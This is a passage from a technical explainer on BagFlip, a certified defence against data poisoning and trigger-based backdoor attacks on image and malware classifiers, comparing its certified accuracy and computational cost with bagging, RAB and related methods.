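BagFlip can certify predictions against more poisoned images because it allows much less change to each one. The bagging certificate from Jia and colleagues holds even if the attacker rewrites each poisoned image completely, so its bound is the same whether one pixel is altered or all 784. When Zhang and colleagues put no limit on the number of altered pixels, bagging did better on MNIST at every level of poisoning, because BagFlip's noise then reduced accuracy without strengthening the bound. With $\alpha = 0.8$, bagging already did better at eight altered pixels per image.

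The malware results come from EMBER, whose training set contains 600,000 programs with 2,351 features each. Against an attacker who altered one feature in each of 1,200 programs, BagFlip with $\alpha = 0.95$ had a certified accuracy of 57.4%. Bagging had a certified accuracy of zero with the same subsample size, and 14.7% with slightly smaller subsamples, which made the two methods equally accurate when there was no attack.

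On EMBER, BagFlip also did better than bagging against large attacks that could alter any number of features. Its certified accuracy was 30.4% at 1,200 poisoned programs. Its bound has no advantage over bagging's in this case, so the noise must have made the models' votes more consistent.

### Attacks with a trigger

For the comparison with *RAB*, Zhang and colleagues used two easier tasks, distinguishing the digits 0 and 1 and distinguishing photographs of aeroplanes and birds. The attacker could alter one value in each poisoned image and one in the test image. The results for *RAB* are the published ones, and those for BagFlip use $\alpha = 0.7$:

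| Task | Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified, no poisoned images | Certified, fewer poisoned images | Certified, more poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | *RAB* | 100% | 74.4% | 0% at 190 | 0% at 380 |
| Digits | BagFlip | 99.5% | 98.0% | 95.8% at 190 | 91.9% at 380 |
| Photographs | *RAB* | 73.3% | 0% | 0% at 10 | 0% at 20 |
| Photographs | BagFlip | 71.7% | 41.0% | 34.6% at 10 | 29.2% at 20 |

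The zeros for *RAB* at 190 and 380 digits agree with the calculation above, in which even noise of $\sigma = 1$ covers only six images. BagFlip does better even though its guarantee is stronger. It certifies that the poisoned models' prediction for the altered test image matches the clean models' prediction for the clean test image, which also rules out a trigger that changes the prediction by fooling the clean models.

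Zhang and colleagues also compared BagFlip with the method of Wang and colleagues on the digits 1 and 7. With $\alpha = 0.95$, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 60% at about 65 poisoned images. They list the earlier method at 36% without poisoning and at zero when the attacker poisons 0.5% of the images. The percentage comparison is slightly unfair to the earlier method, because a certificate for two changes covers one altered pixel in the test image and another in a training image, and one image was 1% of that method's training set. The improvement in the absolute number of poisoned images is still large.

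On full MNIST and on Contagio, a smaller malware collection with 135 features, BagFlip still gave useful certificates against one-feature triggers. On EMBER the certified radii were almost zero, and on CIFAR10 with all ten classes the certified accuracy was zero even without poisoning.

The EMBER failure comes mostly from the chosen noise and the number of models. With $\alpha = 0.95$, a single altered feature in the test program requires a vote share of 0.974. Zhang and colleagues used the same 1,000 models for all 200,000 test programs and divided the error probability among the programs. Even a unanimous vote then establishes a share of only 0.980, so the certificate can tolerate almost no poisoned training data. More noise on the test input would lower the required share, but the detector would probably lose accuracy. Using more models would raise the share that a unanimous vote can establish,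 but would require more training.

### The cost of the lookup table

Training 1,000 models on MNIST took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, similar to the other methods in the comparison. BagFlip also needs a table that lists the certified radius for every possible pair of vote counts for the top two labels. Once the table exists, certifying an input takes only the 1,000 predictions and a lookup. Computing the table for MNIST by the exact method took 85 hours on one processor core, compared with 16 seconds for bagging.

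A faster version reduces this to two hours by ignoring subsamples with many poisoned examples. If subsamples contain 150 examples and the attacker poisons 0.5% of the training set, only about one subsample in 80,000 contains more than six poisoned examples. The method subtracts the probability of these rare cases from the vote share before the attack and assumes they contribute no correct votes after it. This keeps the certificate valid and lowers the guaranteed vote share by no more than the probability of the ignored cases after the attack. Zhang and colleagues set this probability to 0.0001 in their experiments.

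Much of the remaining computation also looks avoidable, because the paper's algorithm sums over all of an example's features, including those that cancel in the likelihood ratio.

For attacks without a trigger in the test input, there is also a simple formula that needs no table. With two classes and a vote share of $p$, the prediction is safe if

$$r < \frac{-n \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2s\,\ell\,(\alpha-\beta)\ln(\alpha/\beta)}.$$

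It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, like Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula for flipped labels, and is considerably looser. In the email example with a vote share of 0.90, it certifies robustness to 12 poisoned emails instead of 20. Bagging certifies robustness to 10, but its guarantee holds even if the attacker rewrites each of them completely.

### Labels as one more feature

When the attacker may also change labels, BagFlip treats each training example's label as an additional feature. The label must then have the same number of possible values as the features and change with the same probability. Otherwise a changed label would contribute a different factor to the likelihood ratio, and the single count $t$ would no longer determine the ratio. Black-and-white images of two digits satisfy this condition, but those of all ten digits do not. Zhang and colleagues suggest separate noise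 levels for labels and for important features as future work.

Using the same noise probability for labels and features is inconvenient because they need different amounts of noise. A model can often recognize a digit when a fifth of its pixels are wrong, but learning from a small subsample becomes much harder when a fifth of the labels are wrong. If the attacker can change only labels, adding noise to them has no benefit, because the attacker can do nothing worse to an example than make its label wrong. Plain bagging did better than BagFlip when tested against label-only attacks. On MNIST with 500 changed labels, BagFlip had a certified accuracy of 38.9%, compared with less than 20% for the random relabelling of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

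The limit $\ell$ counts changes to the label as well as to the features. In the experiment on the digits 1 and 7, $\ell$ was 1, so the attacker could alter one pixel of a training image or change its label, but not both. An ordinary backdoor does both, which requires $\ell = 2$. The same limit then allows two altered pixels in the test image, even if the attacker needs only one. With the noise levels in that experiment, certifying a prediction against two altered pixels requires a vote share of at least 0.9938, which even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models cannot establish.

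The experiment therefore does not certify any prediction against the usual kind of backdoor, in which the attacker marks and relabels the same training examples. A certificate with a separate limit for the test image would not have to allow for the second pixel. Rose and Oprea's framework sets such a limit, separate from its three limits on the training data.
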